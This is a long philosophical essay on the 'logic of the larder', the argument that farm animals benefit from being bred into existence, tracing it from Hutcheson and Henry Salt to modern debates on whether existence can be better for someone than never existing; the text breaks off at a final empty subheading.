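# The logic of the larder: does being bred into existence benefit domesticated animals?

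## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to work?

The logic of the larder is an argument in animal ethics that defends meat eating and livestock farming generally. Farmers breed pigs, cattle, sheep and chickens because people want to eat them or use what they produce, and without that demand the animals would never have lived. Defenders conclude that this use benefits the animals, or at least does them no wrong. A larder is a storage space for food, traditionally for meat (Prindle Institute, 2022). The English vegetarian Henry Salt gave the argument its mocking name in a 1914 book.

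The argument assumes that animals' welfare matters, because if a pig's comfort counted for nothing, providing it would not benefit the pig. It therefore differs from the many defences of meat eating that begin by denying that animals matter much. The English philosopher Roger Scruton wrote as someone who cared about animals. Scruton (1996), in *Animal rights and wrongs*, describes sheep and beef cattle on English pastures as well fed, protected, nursed when ill and quickly killed, and concludes that "it is not just permissible, but positively right, to eat these animals". The American political philosopher Loren Lomasky (2014), in *Is It Wrong to Eat Animals?*, compares "some life and no life", since nobody would have bred the animal without planning to slaughter it. If the animal's life is good enough to outweigh how it ends, he argues, then "meat eating dynamically appraised is a net good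 for it". By "dynamically" he means counting the animals that demand brings into being as well as the one being eaten.

### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The animals would not exist without the demand for them.
2. Existence can be good for the one who exists.
3. These animals' lives are worth living.
4. Whoever gives an animal such a life does it no wrong by the treatment that comes with it.

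Therefore, farming and eating these animals does them no wrong.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and hardly anyone disputes it for most livestock. Americans slaughter about ten billion land animals a year. Mund (2023), in *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter*, points out that few or none of them would exist if people did not inseminate the mothers, assist natural breeding, or pay somebody else to do it. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, uses the term existence-dependence for cases where a particular animal would never have lived without a given act or practice. The dependence is on that specific act or practice, so a pig's existence may depend on a farmer's decision to breed from a certain sow in a certain week, but not on whether the farmer later puts down straw or leaves the concrete bare. The premise is also easier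 to defend for demand as a whole than for any one customer, whose effect on the number of animals bred is, as Lomasky grants, minuscule.

Premise 2 is philosophical. A gift normally goes to someone who already exists, but an animal does not exist before it is created. Calling its creation a "favour" blurs the difference between being good for the animal and being better for it than never existing. In *Eating animals the nice way*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2008) accepts that coming into existence with a good life can be good for an animal. He denies that it can be better for the animal than never existing, since there is nobody for whom never existing would have been worse.

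Premise 3 concerns how the animals live, and it can be true of one farm and false of another. A life is worth living if it contains more good than bad for the animal living it. The zero point is a life that is neither good nor bad for the animal. A life above that point can still contain a great deal of misery, so the standard is low. The animal's usefulness to others does not affect whether its life meets the standard.

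Defenders disagree about how much farming gives animals lives that are good on balance. Scruton excludes battery farms, whose products he associates with a "living death", and he thinks it wrong to keep pigs or chickens in such unnatural conditions however little they suffer. Lomasky thinks much of what people call factory farming is consistent with good lives on balance, so he and Scruton would disagree about many supermarket products despite sharing a form of argument. Michael Gill's reply to Lomasky, *On Eating Animals* (2014), argues that it would be better for animals on factory farms never to have been born.

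Philosophers therefore tend to test the argument where it is strongest. McMahan discusses "benign carnivorism", in which farmers rear animals humanely and kill them painlessly after a considerable part of their natural lifespan. Mund assumes ideally humane conditions and adds that perhaps no existing farm provides them. If the argument fails for animals like these, it is hard to see how it could succeed for a caged hen, but success for them would not settle the hen's case.

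Premise 4 is the moral premise, and it is easy to leave unstated. Even if a pig owes its life to a farmer and that life is good, those facts alone don't establish what the farmer may do to the pig. Mund therefore asks both sides to state the ethical principle that is supposed to connect the facts to their conclusions. Lomasky proposes that a practice is acceptable if it benefits both humans and animals.

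The premise is also ambiguous. Saying that treatment "comes with" a life can mean that the life would have been impossible without it, or only that farmers usually treat animals that way. Scruton defends early slaughter in the first sense. He argues that feeding an animal after it has stopped growing raises the price of meat, and so threatens the practice of producing it, to which the animal owes its life. The same defence doesn't apply to a bare floor that saves the farmer a few pence. A defender who establishes the premise in the first sense but applies it in the second excuses far more than the argument supports.

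### One pig in numbers

An example helps to distinguish the comparisons. A pig's life on a farm might contain +60 of good, from food, company, sleep and rooting about, and −45 of bad, from crowding, illness and fear. The net is +15, so the life is worth living. The farmer could have given the same pig a life of +40. If the farmer had not bred the pig, it would have no life to score. The units are invented for illustration, and the exact numbers don't matter.

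| What the farmer does | The pig's life, on balance |
|---|---|
| Breeds the pig and keeps it badly | +15 |
| Breeds the same pig and keeps it well | +40 |
| Does not breed the pig | No life to score |

Heikkinen describes these three options for a livestock farmer. The last entry is deliberately left without a score, rather than given a zero. A pig with a score of zero has lived a life in which the good and the bad balanced out, whereas if the farmer breeds nothing, there is no pig to score. The dispute over premise 2 is partly about whether we may still treat the missing score as a zero and say that the pig gained 15 by being born.

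Defenders of the larder argument compare +15 with no life at all, so the pig seems to have benefited. If +15 is instead compared with +40, as critics propose, the farmer seems to have given the pig less than it should have had. Both calculations are correct, and much of the disagreement is about which comparison should be used to judge which act.

Each score applies to an individual animal, and the argument is about what is good for that animal, not the survival of its breed or the evolutionary success of its species. If every pig of a rare breed had a life of −10, ten thousand of them would keep the breed going, but none would have benefited from being bred. Domestication has greatly increased the number of chickens, which some people count as doing well, but no individual chicken is better off because there are so many. Scruton also draws this distinction. He defends angling partly by appealing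 to the good of the fish "as a species", but his case for eating cattle rests on the comfortable lives of particular cattle.

### Benefit, permission and duty

People draw at least three conclusions from the premises and often shift between them. The first is that the practice benefits the animals, and the second is that it is permissible. The third and strongest is that we ought to breed more animals, and presumably eat more of them, so that there are more good lives.

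In the passage on pasture animals, Scruton moves from "permissible" to "right" within a sentence. Scruton's *Talk on the wild side* (1996), a newspaper article from the same year, adds that arguably we ought to eat well-kept animals because their existence depends on it. By 2006 he was writing of a duty to eat meat. But the extract in Animal Ethics' *Roger Scruton on the Duty to Eat Meat* (2011) shows that he bases this duty on a further claim about markets. He argues that if only people indifferent to suffering bought meat, no customer would reward a farmer for kindness, and compassionate farming would end. One could accept that reasoning and still deny that existence benefits anyone.

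Showing that a farmer's actions benefit an animal on the whole does not show that each of them is permissible. Suppose the farmer kicks the pig one morning for amusement, and the pig's +15 already takes the kick into account. The pig's life is still good on balance, but hardly anyone would say that this excuses the kick.

A defender of the argument can hold that breeding animals is permissible without proving that it benefits them. Heikkinen observes that the defender can claim only that existing is not worse for the animal than never existing. This weaker claim is much harder to deny, because if it were false, we would hardly ever be justified in creating anyone. But a defender who relies on it can no longer say that breeding a pig does the pig a kindness.

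A duty to breed needs something stronger than either, a reason to create an animal that does not yet exist. Whether there is such a reason depends largely on which of two broad views of ethics one holds. On a person-affecting view, an act is wrong only if it wrongs, or is worse for, some particular individual, human or animal. A farmer who decides not to breed our pig has not wronged it, because it never exists. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better or worse without being so for any particular individual. Someone who takes this view can say that a world with the +15 pig is better than a world without it, and that this gives us some reason to create it.

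McMahan argues that no animal has an interest in being caused to exist, so the case for starting humane meat production cannot rest on the interests of the animals it would create. That leaves the human interest in eating meat and any impersonal reasons there may be, and he notes that we usually give impersonal reasons little or no weight when deciding whether to have a child. A defender can accept all this and claim only that the practice is permissible, since people who want to eat meat do not need a duty to motivate them.

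Two versions of the larder argument, which often share a name, also differ in which of the two views they rely on. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer describes one, which he calls the replaceability argument, in the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011): meat eaters cause one animal to lose its life, but their demand also causes farmers to breed another, and the benefit to the second makes up for the loss to the first. He mentions the food writers Michael Pollan and Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall among those who have recently revived it. This version is impersonal. If a farmer kills our pig and breeds another with an equally good life ahead of it, total welfare may be no lower, but the first pig doesn't benefit from the second pig's life. Lomasky's version concerns a single animal that both benefits from being given a life and bears the harm of being killed, so objections to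 replacing one animal with another don't apply to it.

### Which act is the argument supposed to excuse?

Farming involves at least four acts that need separate treatment: creating an animal, keeping it badly, killing it, and buying its products. Different people usually perform these acts, and the fact that the animal would not have existed without farming bears differently on each one.

The argument works best for the decision to breed an animal. Our pig would not have lived if the farmer had not bred it, so the choice at that moment is between some life and no life. The argument applies less well to keeping the pig badly, because the pig already exists when the farmer decides how much space to allow it, and the alternative to a life at +15 is then a life at +40.

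Killing also happens to an animal that already exists. The −45 does not include the years that slaughter takes away, because the pig never lives through them, so they are easy to overlook. McMahan holds that the practice of humane farming, taken as a whole, can be good for an animal even though the killing itself is bad for it and worse than letting it live on. A defender must then explain why the overall benefit would justify the killing. Some philosophers doubt that killing a pig or a chicken needs any justification, because the animal has no desires about the distant future that death could frustrate. Mund assumes, without trying to prove it, that painlessly killing a typical farm animal requires at least a moderately strong justification, and treats sending it to slaughter as morally much the same as cutting its throat. The discussion below also assumes that killing needs some justification.

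A shopper who buys a pork chop cannot improve the life of the pig it came from, because that pig is already dead. At most, the purchase encourages a farmer to breed another pig, and the shopper has little say in how that pig will live. Podgorski's *The Diner's Defence* defends some meat eating on the grounds that producers can prevent an animal's suffering without preventing its existence, while consumers cannot. Mund likewise thinks that people who buy humanely produced meat might not wrong the animals their purchases bring into existence, but that the people who slaughter those animals generally do.

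## Who first made the argument, and how did Henry Salt answer it?

The larder argument was in print more than 160 years before Salt named it. Francis Hutcheson, the Scottish philosopher who taught Adam Smith, included a version in his *Short Introduction to Moral Philosophy*, published in Latin in 1742 and in English in 1747. The economist Daniel Klein reprints the English passage on Econlib. Hutcheson begins by saying that natural pity ought to restrain people from any cruelty to animals that isn't necessary to prevent human misery. He then describes an exchange in which tame working animals would die of hunger, cold or predators if people did not look after them, and people could not look after them without their labour. Animals that cannot work provide milk, wool or hair in return for pasture and protection.

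Hutcheson thinks people could rightly slaughter animals for meat if the human population grew until many would starve without it, because a quick death at human hands hurts less than a natural one. He adds that if people could not use animals in this way, far fewer of the useful kinds would "come into life or be preserved in it", and those few would live in greater danger and misery. He mentions existence only briefly in an argument that is mostly about protection and food.

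That sentence also fails to distinguish animals that would have lived anyway from those that would never have lived. The first group may be better off on a farm than in the wild, but the second has not escaped the wild, because those animals would otherwise not have existed. A defender can compare an animal's life on a farm with life in the wild or with never existing, but cannot make both comparisons about the same animal.

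By 1776 Samuel Johnson, the critic and dictionary-maker, had made the argument briefly. People talk a lot about the misery we cause to animals, he said, "but they are recompensed by existence", since there would be far fewer of them if they were not useful to us. His biographer James Boswell noted that the argument was in Hutcheson's "Moral Philosophy". The Reading Experience Database, which collects records of what people read, takes this to mean the *System of Moral Philosophy*, a longer work published in 1755, after Hutcheson's death.

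For Johnson, existence compensates animals for what people do to them, whereas in the *Short Introduction* animals compensate people for looking after them. He also leaves out Hutcheson's condition that any cruelty must prevent some human misery, so his remark sets no limit on how much misery existence might make up for. Boswell was not persuaded, and in *Life of Johnson, Volume 3* he asks whether animals that suffer so much in human service would accept existence on the terms on which they have it.

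Some accounts also count Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, among the early defenders, because of a footnote he published in 1789. In it, Bentham says we may eat animals because we are the better for it and "they are never the worse". He reasons that animals do not spend long dreading their deaths, and that slaughter can be quicker and less painful than a natural death. Both reasons concern animals that are already alive, and Bentham does not claim that they gained anything from being bred. He also says he sees no reason why we should be allowed to torment animals. A person could accept either his view or the larder argument without the other, but if Bentham is right about painless death, the larder argument becomes easier to defend, since killing then takes little away from the supposed benefit.

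### The pigeon-shooting debate of 1883

A century later the argument came up in Parliament, in a debate Salt was still quoting in 1928. On 7 March 1883 the House of Commons considered a bill to ban shooting at pigeons released from traps. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, includes the speech by the bill's sponsor, a Glasgow MP named Anderson. He described how trappers tore out the birds' tail feathers and put pepper on the wound, or put out one eye so that a bird would fly to the side it could still see.

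Sir Herbert Maxwell opposed the bill. He said he was no advocate of pigeon-shooting and mainly feared for other field sports, but he also asked Anderson to consider the bill from the pigeons' standpoint. He argued that nobody would breed the birds, which shooters called blue-rocks, if nobody could shoot them. He asked whether Anderson, if he were a blue-rock, would accept a short and happy life with a violent end or reject life on those terms. Maxwell thought the existing law was more merciful to the pigeons than the bill. He made the same case for hunting, saying that without it foxes would have disappeared from the country long ago.

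W. E. Forster, the MP for Bradford, replied that Anderson would find the exercise difficult, because he would have to imagine himself as a blue-rock "before it was born". Forster was joking, but there is a flaw in Maxwell's question, because nobody can accept or refuse life before having one. The same objection applies to Boswell, who asked much the same question but expected the opposite answer. The Spectator reported that the bill passed its second reading by 195 votes to 40, after Anderson dropped a clause that would have protected captive wild animals.

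### Salt's first replies

Salt left his post as a master at Eton for a labourer's cottage in Surrey. Peter Singer (1990) recounts in *Salt of the Earth* that he later founded the Humanitarian League, which brought together prison reformers, vegetarians and opponents of vivisection. Salt published a book on animals' rights in 1892, and the philosopher D. G. Ritchie answered it in *Natural Rights* (1895). Ritchie asked whether a world of vegetarians would contain any sheep or cattle, "well cared for, and guarded against starvation". He introduced the question with a saying already in circulation, that there would be no pigs if all the world were Jews, who by tradition do not eat pork. Leslie Stephen, a critic and historian of ideas, repeated the saying in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896) and made the point in words that later writers borrowed: "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in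 the demand for bacon."

Salt replied to both men that December in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896). He imagines Stephen stopping at a butcher's window to congratulate a pig's carcass. In this scene, Stephen has been the pig's benefactor because he ate part of its predecessor, and by eating this one he will benefit a pig not yet born.

The joke shows that "the pig" is ambiguous. This year's demand for bacon pays for the slaughter of one pig and the breeding of another. Stephen's line is most plausible if it refers to pigs not yet bred, but those pigs don't exist, so they have no interests.

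Salt then lets the pig answer. It complains that the philosopher decided to eat it before looking for a moral reason. It says it never agreed to live "on condition of my own butchery", and that people house it in filth and kill it brutally. In his own voice, Salt compares Stephen to the Inquisitors, who tortured people in this world to save their souls in the next. He thinks both bring another existence into a question that concerns only this one.

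Salt replied at greater length in *The Sanctity of Life* (1898), a pamphlet against the surgeon Sir Henry Thompson. Thompson had gone further than Ritchie or Stephen. He told kind-hearted readers that a meat eater could take pleasure in promoting life, because breeding for food "confers life on millions of beings" in conditions far more comfortable than those of wild animals. Hutcheson had made the same double comparison. Thompson added that death takes the animals by surprise and is almost instantaneous, or should be if the slaughterman shows ordinary skill.

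Thompson had said that people almost universally accept life as a precious heritage. Salt objects to the word "accepted". Accepting something requires a free choice, he argues, and consciousness begins only with life, so at most we acquiesce in having been born. He cites Forster here but changes what Forster said. In Salt's retelling, Forster told the House that we have to consider a blue-rock in existence, not one before existence. In Hansard, Forster says only that it would be hard to imagine being an unborn pigeon. Salt himself added the moral principle that we should attend to animals once they exist.

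In the pamphlet, Salt also responds to Thompson's enthusiasm for increasing the amount of life. He points out that land used for grain and fruit supports many more people than land used for cattle, so giving more of England to livestock would mean fewer human lives for the sake of more beef and mutton. That reply would have mattered to Hutcheson, who thought the interest of the whole animal system required more human beings even if it meant fewer animals.

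Stanton Coit, a leader of the ethical societies, made the case for more life most openly. He argued in the same year that if the wish to eat beef would produce the greatest number of the happiest cattle, then eating beef was to that extent commendable. His version of the argument is impersonal. He admitted a practical worry that people who came to love each of their cattle might no longer enjoy the flavour of beef.

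### The essays of 1914 and 1923

In a September 1896 article, Salt called the argument "the metaphysical argument, beloved of learned men". In the title essay of his 1914 collection, *The Humanities of Diet*, he called it "the logic of the larder", still describing it as beloved of learned men, and mocked it as "an imaginary ante-natal choice in an imaginary ante-natal condition". The collection also includes a short piece on the argument, headed "Logic of the Larder".

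Much of that piece condenses the pamphlet against Thompson, but Salt made some important changes. In 1898 he had written that if being brought into the world is an advantage to an animal, "there is no treatment that cannot be justified". By 1914 he had changed this to "hardly any treatment". He also says that the reasoning would justify breeding animals for profit or pastime "when their life is a fairly happy one". These qualifications make his charge fairer, because a defender who appeals to the value of an animal's life need not excuse treatment that makes that life worthless. Salt adds that a living person may well feel that he would rather have lived than not, but that such a person already has "the terra firma of existence to argue from", and that anyone who tries to argue from the position of the non-existent talks nonsense.

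In *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), Salt criticised W. R. Inge, the Dean of St Paul's Cathedral. Inge accepted much of Salt's case, writing that Darwin had shown animals to be our distant cousins, with "as good a right on this planet as we have", and that we therefore had obligations to them which earlier generations had not recognised. But he stopped short of vegetarianism. He said that all nature eats and is eaten, and that "if we assume that survival has a value for the brutes", nobody has as great an interest in the demand for pork as the pig. The word "survival" fits the breed much better than it fits an individual pig being fattened for slaughter.

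Inge also thought that people would soon regard killing animals for pleasure as barbarous. Salt replied that fox-hunters and pigeon-shooters defended their sports with the same argument Inge had just used for pork. Five years later Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that, from the animals' point of view, a violent death was presumably better than never having existed. Salt (1928) answered in *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, a letter to *The Spectator*, that there is no such thing as a non-existent animal, and that our duties to animals begin at their birth.

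### Salt's objections, taken separately

Salt's objections have different targets, but he usually ran them together, sometimes within one paragraph, so they are easy to misread as a single argument about non-existence. Most of them do not depend on his view that existence and non-existence cannot be compared.

| Salt's objection | What it attacks | Does it still apply if existence can benefit an animal? |
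|---|---|---|
| Real pigs live and die badly | The claim that farmed lives are worth living | Yes |
| Meat eaters found the reason after deciding to eat | The defender's motives | Yes |
| No animal agreed to the bargain | The claim that an animal owes its death in return for its life | Yes |
| The argument would also excuse slave-breeders, parents and cannibals | The step from giving life to permission for what follows | Yes |
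| Nothing can be good or bad for the non-existent | The claim that birth is an advantage | No |

Salt's objection about real pigs rests on facts about how they live and doesn't depend on a philosophy of existence. He pointed to the sty, the crammed fowl, the long journeys by ship and rail, and the slaughterhouse. He seized on Thompson's admission that death only "should be" painless, and in *The Humanities of Diet* he says that meat eaters ought to make the improvements first and the excuses afterwards. The objection would not apply to a farmer who had already made the improvements. Singer, writing in 1990, thought that conditions on intensive farms made much of the philosophical debate irrelevant to nearly all the meat eaten in developed countries.

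Salt's argument was weaker when he compared farms with nature. He quoted the naturalists Alfred Russel Wallace and W. H. Hudson, who held that wild animals have full and happy lives. Hudson believed that only restraint and disease could make an animal miserable. Their view answers Thompson's claim that farmed animals live better than wild ones. But a farmed pig could have a worse life than a wild boar and still have a life worth living, and even if nature were as cruel as Thompson supposed, that would not make the pig's life good.

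The complaint about motives is the weakest of the five, because an argument that somebody adopts for a bad reason can still be sound. In the 1923 essay, Salt tells of a dress reformer whom the British Museum refused to admit to its reading room. The man demanded to know which item of his costume was at fault, starting with his missing hat, and the officials kept saying no until only his sandals were left, so they had to object to those. Salt thought that meat eaters had likewise turned to the larder argument only after everything else had failed. He may have been right about some of them, and it is reasonable to look hard at an argument when the people who offer it also benefit from its conclusion.

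Salt's point about the bargain counts against anyone who describes slaughter as something the animal owes in return for its life. Hutcheson writes of compensation, and Maxwell asks whether the pigeon would accept the terms. A pig cannot have agreed to terms before it existed, and it could not understand them afterwards. Even if its life is a great benefit, the pig did not ask for it, and someone who gives an unrequested benefit cannot normally decide what is owed in return and take it by force. A defender can avoid this objection by not describing slaughter as part of an exchange. Lomasky's claim that the animal benefits overall, for instance, does not depend on any agreement, though the killing still has to be justified.

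The same gap makes the comparison with slavery forceful. Suppose a slave-breeder causes the birth of a child who would otherwise never have lived, and the child's life in slavery contains more good than bad. If giving someone a worthwhile life entitles the giver to impose the treatment that comes with it, the slave-breeder has done nothing wrong. Almost everyone rejects that conclusion. Salt applies the same reasoning to parents who ill-treat the children they brought into the world, and to cannibals who breed their victims. He says vivisectors could use it too, by asking how a few hours of agony could count against the enormous benefit of life.

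In each of these cases Salt can grant that existence is a benefit. He objects to what the benefit is supposed to permit, so his objection remains even if he is wrong about non-existence. Insisting that the animal has a good life doesn't help the defender either, since the child in the example has one too.

Thompson distinguished animals from people by saying that an animal does not foresee its death. Salt replied by citing an article in which the archaeologist Flinders Petrie claimed that Chinese and African people were indifferent to death. Salt did not need these crude generalisations, because elsewhere in the same pamphlet he cites an old report of people in Peru who fattened and ate the children of their captives. A baby does not foresee its death any more than a lamb does, so lack of foresight cannot be what makes it acceptable to eat the lamb.

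Defenders have a better reply, that human beings have rights animals lack. If so, breeding slaves violates rights in a way that farming pigs does not. But the defence then depends largely on pigs having a lower moral standing, and the farmer needs to defend that view as well as pointing out that pigs owe their lives to farming. Salt's comparison shows that giving a being a worthwhile life is not enough by itself to excuse what the giver does to it next, though it doesn't show that farming is as bad as slavery.

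### Does non-existence rule out a benefit?

Salt considered his point about non-existence the most important one. He argued that we can call an existing life happy or unhappy but can say nothing about non-existence, so there is nothing to compare the life with. In the example of the pig with a life of +15, he would object to entering a zero in the empty row and claiming a gain of 15.

Singer points out that if we cannot benefit the non-existent, it seems that we cannot harm them either. Suppose a couple know that, because of a genetic defect, any child they conceive will suffer great pain for six months and then die. Conceiving that child would surely be bad, and Singer expects that Salt, as a humanitarian, would have agreed. But if that is bad because it harms the child, why is conceiving a happy child not good because it benefits the child? Salt's letter of 1928 does not easily resolve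 this problem. If duties begin at birth, parents who do everything they can for the child afterwards have failed in no duty to it, yet conceiving it still looks like a serious mistake.

Salt also conceded more than he seems to have noticed. In 1914 he allowed that a living person may be glad to have lived, and in 1928 that an animal, once born, might consider itself fortunate. A defender of the argument could build on this with McMahan's position that a life can be good for a pig without being better for it than never existing. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough to make being born a benefit.

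Salt drew support from the Roman poet Lucretius, who was arguing against people who said that the gods had made the world for our sake and that we should praise them for it. Lucretius said that anyone already born must want to stay alive for as long as pleasure holds him, but he asked what harm there could be in not being born for someone who had never tasted life. *A Metaphysic of the Larder* presents the passage as exposing the fallacy that there is any profit in existence.

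Lucretius's point in the passage is that never being born harms nobody, which is very plausible, because there is nobody to harm. It does not follow that being born benefits nobody. To conclude that, Salt needs a further principle, that something can be good for us only if going without it would have been worse for us, and this principle is what the two sides disagree about. Singer's case of the child who suffers for six months bears on it too. Never being born would not have been a relief to the child, since there would have been no child to feel relieved, yet the suffering is plainly bad for the child. If a life can be bad for someone who would otherwise never have existed, Lucretius gives us no reason to deny that a life can also be good for such a person.

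The passage does support the person-affecting point that a farmer who stops breeding pigs wrongs no pig, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that vegetarians are depriving animals of life. Lucretius's remark about those already born is also a problem for defenders of slaughter, though Salt does not use it. If anyone already born has reason to go on living while life is pleasant, then the better the farmer has made a pig's life, the more the pig loses when it is killed.

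## Can being brought into existence be good for anyone?

Salt held that comparing existence with non-existence is nonsense. In *The Value of Existence*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) quote a similar complaint that the philosopher Jan Narveson made in 1967. Narveson asked whose happiness increases when a child is born, and answered that nobody's does. He thought it was nonsense to say that the child is or isn't happier as a result of being born, because there is nothing to compare the child's happiness with.

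Both men look for someone whom birth could make better off, and find that no one exists beforehand. But acts can affect beings who do not exist yet. Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most later work on these questions, imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it later wounds a child who did not exist when he left it. Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, uses the case to show that an act can harm someone who comes to exist later. Presumably an act can benefit such a person too.

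The child still differs from our pig with its life of +15. The child would have walked through the wood unhurt if Parfit had picked up the glass, but there would have been no pig if the farmer had not bred it. The serious form of Salt's objection is about this lack of any condition the pig would otherwise have been in, and it would remain even if nobody mistakenly pictured unborn animals waiting for life.

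### Two kinds of benefit

The philosopher Bykvist distinguishes two meanings of "benefit". A benefit is comparative if it puts someone in a state that is better for them than some alternative, and noncomparative, or "absolute" in Bykvist's term, if that state is simply good for them. A lottery winner who can at last lead a rich and fulfilling life benefits in both senses. A dying cancer patient whose treatment eases her suffering without ending it benefits only comparatively, since her state is still bad. Harms divide in the same way. A fairly rich person who loses some money is worse off than before but may still be doing well.

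Suppose the farmer has already bred the pig and decides to keep it well, raising its lifetime welfare from +15 to +40. Nobody in this debate denies that this gain of 25 is a comparative benefit, because the same pig exists either way. The dispute is about whether the earlier decision to breed the pig also benefited it.

### Broome's argument

The philosopher John Broome gave the objection its standard modern form in 1999. He wrote about people, but the argument applies equally to pigs.

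1. Suppose that living at +15 is better for the pig than never living.
2. Then never living is worse for the pig than living at +15.
3. So if the pig had never lived, that would have been worse for it.
4. But if the pig had never lived, there would have been no pig for anything to be worse for.
5. So living at +15 is not better for the pig than never living.

Most opponents deny step 3, which moves from a comparison about a pig that exists to a claim about what would have been true if that pig had never existed. Bykvist accepts the step and calls the principle behind it Accessibility. Under this principle, if one state is worse for someone than another, it would still be worse for them if it actually came about. This is easy to accept in ordinary cases. For example, if poverty is worse for me than wealth, it would still be worse for me if I were poor.

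Step 2 relies on the principle that if one thing is better than another, the second is worse than the first. The Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg rejects this principle, and holds that creating a happy person can be better for that person even though not creating them is not worse for them. Few have followed Ryberg, and Bykvist calls this a desperate move, like denying that "shorter than" is the reverse of "taller than".

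Even if Broome's argument is right, it can still matter whether we create a happy animal or a miserable one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, explain that Broome evaluates an additional life by its effect on the value of the world. He supposes that there is some level of welfare at which adding an individual makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding an individual above that level makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. On this account, a farmer might improve the world by breeding our pig if +15 is above that level, but the pig would be no better off than if it had never lived. Lomasky therefore could not use this account to show that meat eating is a net good for the animal.

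The appeal to the world's value is necessary. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a choice between two futures, one in which everybody has an excellent life and another in which an equal number of different people have hellish lives. The present population fares equally well in both. Suppose that existence is never better or worse for anyone than non-existence, and that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some individual. Then the excellent future is not better than the hellish one, because it is better for nobody. The same would hold for a farmer choosing between a contented herd and a different herd in torment. Most philosophers, including Broome, avoid this result by rejecting the second supposition. Others want to keep it, so they look for a fault in Broome's argument.

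### Giving non-existence a score of zero

The quickest way to compare the outcomes is to enter zero for the pig that the farmer never breeds. Breeding the pig then gives it 15 more than it would have had. The Danish philosopher Nils Holtug argued for this zero, which many writers had merely stipulated. If a person exists but nothing good or bad ever happens to them, their life has a value of zero for them. Nothing good or bad happens to a person who never exists either, so for the same reason we may give their non-existence a value of zero.

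Broome replied that having no value differs from having a value of zero. Logic has no temperature, but that does not mean its temperature is zero and it is therefore colder than the ocean. Holtug answered that value is unlike temperature, because a value of zero is simply the absence of good and bad things.

Bykvist sides with Broome but thinks the main fault is in Holtug's phrase about a person "who does not exist", which suggests that somebody is there with nothing happening to them. Something can be neutral for a pig only if the pig exists. Defining "neutral" as neither good nor bad for the individual does not help, because the number 6 would then be neutral for you. Worse, if I did not exist and you were in pain, your pain would be bad for you but neutral for me, and so better for me than for you. Anyone who cared about equality of welfare would also have to count all merely possible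 people at zero, so the only perfectly equal world would be one in which everyone alive was at zero too.

The American philosopher Melinda Roberts argues that a person who does not exist has zero wellbeing. She imagines a woman, Nora, whose life is worse than nothing. Roberts says that where Nora does not exist, she has no properties, and an empty set of properties adds up to zero wellbeing. She concludes that it would have been better for Nora never to have existed. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that a life can be worse for someone than non-existence, but they find her argument contradictory because having zero wellbeing is itself a property. They hold that someone must exist to have any level of wellbeing.

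Some objections to assigning a welfare level of zero to never existing seem to me stronger than others when the question is about farm animals, but the objection that an animal that never exists isn't there to have a welfare level is enough to reject the assignment.

 A zero for the unborn pig is convenient for arithmetic, but it doesn't describe how things are for any pig.

### Better for the pig, though its absence would not have been worse

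Arrhenius and Rabinowicz compare existing with never existing without assigning zero wellbeing to never existing. They point out that "better for" relates two states and the individual for whom one is better than the other. A relation can hold only if everything it relates exists. States of affairs are abstract, so the state in which our pig never lives exists as a possibility even though it did not come about. The pig, however, is a concrete animal and exists only if somebody breeds it.

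Once the farmer has bred the pig, all three things are present, and living at +15 can be better for the pig than never living. If so, never living is worse for it. But if the farmer had not bred the pig, one of the three would have been missing, and nothing would have been better or worse for it. Broome's step 3 therefore fails. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve read Holtug as rejecting this step as well as the zero.

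If "better for the pig" does not mean that the pig has higher welfare in one case than in the other, it needs another meaning. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define it by imagining a guardian angel who cares only about the one creature in its charge. One state is better for the pig than another if the angel would prefer it for the pig's sake. The angel would prefer a life at +15 to no life, and no life to a life of misery. This approach suits animals because a pig, unlike a person who can say she is glad to have lived, presumably has no opinion about never having existed. They admit that the account may be circular, since preferring something "for the pig's sake" may just mean preferring what is better for it.

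Bykvist explains the angel's preferences differently. An angel who cares about the pig wants bad things not to happen to it, and sometimes the only way to prevent them is for the pig never to exist. Non-existence would then be good, like a vaccine, because of what it prevents. But the pig never exists to receive the protection, so Bykvist declines to call it a benefit.

He also argues that a comparison which holds only if the animal exists is a poor guide to action. Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to breed a pig whose life would have a value of −10 for it, and he follows the principle that an act is wrong if it is worse for someone and better for nobody. If he breeds the pig, existence is worse for it than non-existence, so breeding it is wrong. If he does not, there is no pig for existence to be worse for, and it is false that breeding it would have been wrong. The farmer would therefore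 need to know whether he was going to breed the pig before he could work out whether he ought to.

The result is stranger if the farmer must breed one of two possible pigs, each of which would have a life of −10. He wrongs whichever pig he breeds, and breeding the other would have been permissible. Bykvist grants that one can repair the moral principle by looking only at how good or bad each life would be in itself, but he says the comparison with non-existence then plays no part in the principle.

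Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve find a related shift very peculiar. While the farmer is still deciding whether to breed the −10 pig, the angel can say that never existing would be better for it. Once the farmer has irrevocably decided against breeding it, that is no longer true, even though the farmer decided as the angel wished.

Their own solution is to reject step 4. They argue that we often talk sensibly about individuals who never existed, such as the further children Lord Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar. If we describe such a child well enough to pick out a particular person, and the child would have had a great life, we can say that never being born was worse for him. Saying so does not assign him any level of welfare, not even zero.

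If existing can be better for someone than never existing, then things have gone worse than they might have for a very large number of possible beings. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine that either Fiona or Georgina could exist, but not both. Fiona's life would be worth 70 and Georgina's 69. If coming into existence were a benefit like any other, fairness would seem to require giving them equal chances of it, just as it would if both were alive and needed the same medicine, which is hard to believe. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that a benefit to someone who may never exist does not always carry the same moral force as a benefit to someone who exists anyway, but they do not explain why. A defender of farming who relied on their view could say that a pig that was never bred has missed something, but could not assume that its loss counts for much.

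### Good for the pig, without being better

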